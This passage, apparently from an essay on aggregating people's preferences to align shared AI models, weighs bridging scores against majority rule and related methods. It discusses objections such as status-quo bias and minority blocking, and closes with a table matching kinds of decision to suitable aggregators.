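The case for bridging is that one model often serves everyone. A pupil who dislikes the school district's AI tutor, for example, can't choose a different one. Under majority rule, the same 30% of people could lose every vote on how such a system behaves, and they would then have little reason to regard it as theirs. Bridging requires some support in every group, so no group is simply overruled. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) study "losers' consent", which is whether people who don't get their preferred outcome still accept it as fair. They say that researchers working on AI in collective decisions have paid far less attention to such questions than to scale. A bridging score should make this consent easier to win but doesn't measure it, so a team would have to ask the people on the losing side whether they accept the outcome as fair.

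One objection is that bridging favours whatever is already acceptable. Freedman imagines researchers building a powerful AI in 1956 and aligning it with the values of the time. A majority vote would have been bad, and a bridging score could also have blocked reforms that most people supported but one group still resisted. Repeating the vote every year or two helps as long as opinion can still change, but less so if people have come to see the model's current behaviour as normal.

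Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that critics also fault Borda count because it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. Going back to pooled training would not avoid this problem. Chakraborty and colleagues worry that consensus-based methods may under-represent marginalised people, which is a risk when those people are too few or too scattered to form an opinion group.

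Critics can also object that bridging lets a small group block what nearly everyone wants, and that a block favours whatever the model already does. Suppose 70% of people want a chatbot to warn users about gambling and the other 30% don't. If the minority blocks the principle, the chatbot continues without warnings, as the minority wanted. The opposite principle would also fail, so the outcome depends on what the chatbot did before the vote. A team can reduce this bias by including the current behaviour as an option in the vote. It can also make a group's power depend on its size, through a weighted p-mean or the proportional veto. A full block seems easiest to justify when the issue is whether a model may insult or endanger the group that objects.

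The most practical objection is that when groups truly conflict, the highest-scoring answer may not be common ground. C scored highest in the example, even though 55% of each group rejects it. The usual reply is that the model should decline to take a side or present several views on such questions. A team can test this by including such an answer in the vote. If answer D sets out both positions fairly, and 75% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller one accept it, its GAC is 0.53, higher than that of any other answer.

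This works for many political questions. Halpern and colleagues, in their work on ensembles, agree that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but they warn that too many refusals make a system less useful and that neutral-sounding answers can still be slanted. Presenting two views is also misleading when one of them is false. And some systems can't abstain. A hospital's triage tool has to put someone first, and if the groups disagree about whom, someone with the authority to decide must choose and explain why.

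A bridging score therefore suits shared rules of conduct best when leaving a rule out does little harm.

### Matching the decision to an aggregator

The last column assumes a like-minded minority of 30%.

| Decision | Data available | Suitable aggregator | What the minority gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of conduct for a shared model | Agree and disagree votes, with identities | Bridging score, with a minimum level of support in every group | Can block a rule |
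| Overall behaviour of a shared model | Comparisons with identities | Max-min training, or equal weight for each group's reward | As much influence as the majority |
| Creative or open-ended answers | Several raters per comparison, no identities | Calibrated ensemble | About 30% of the weight, but perhaps no model of its own |
| One text chosen from many drafts | Rankings or many comparisons | Proportional veto | Can exclude roughly its worst 30% of options |
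| Repeated decisions while values change | Comparisons with identities, plus regular small updates | Jury of personal reward models | Depends on the voting rule |
| A report on what people think | Votes on many statements | Proportional set | About three statements in ten |
| Tone, length and other personal matters | Each user's own choices | Separate settings | Its own preference |
| A contested question with no widely accepted answer | Votes that include a balanced answer and a refusal | Bridging score, then several views or abstention | No official answer against it |
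| Tasks on which raters mostly agree | Ordinary comparisons | Pooled training | Little protection, but little to lose |
| A question of fact | Evidence, not preferences | None | The same answer as everyone else |
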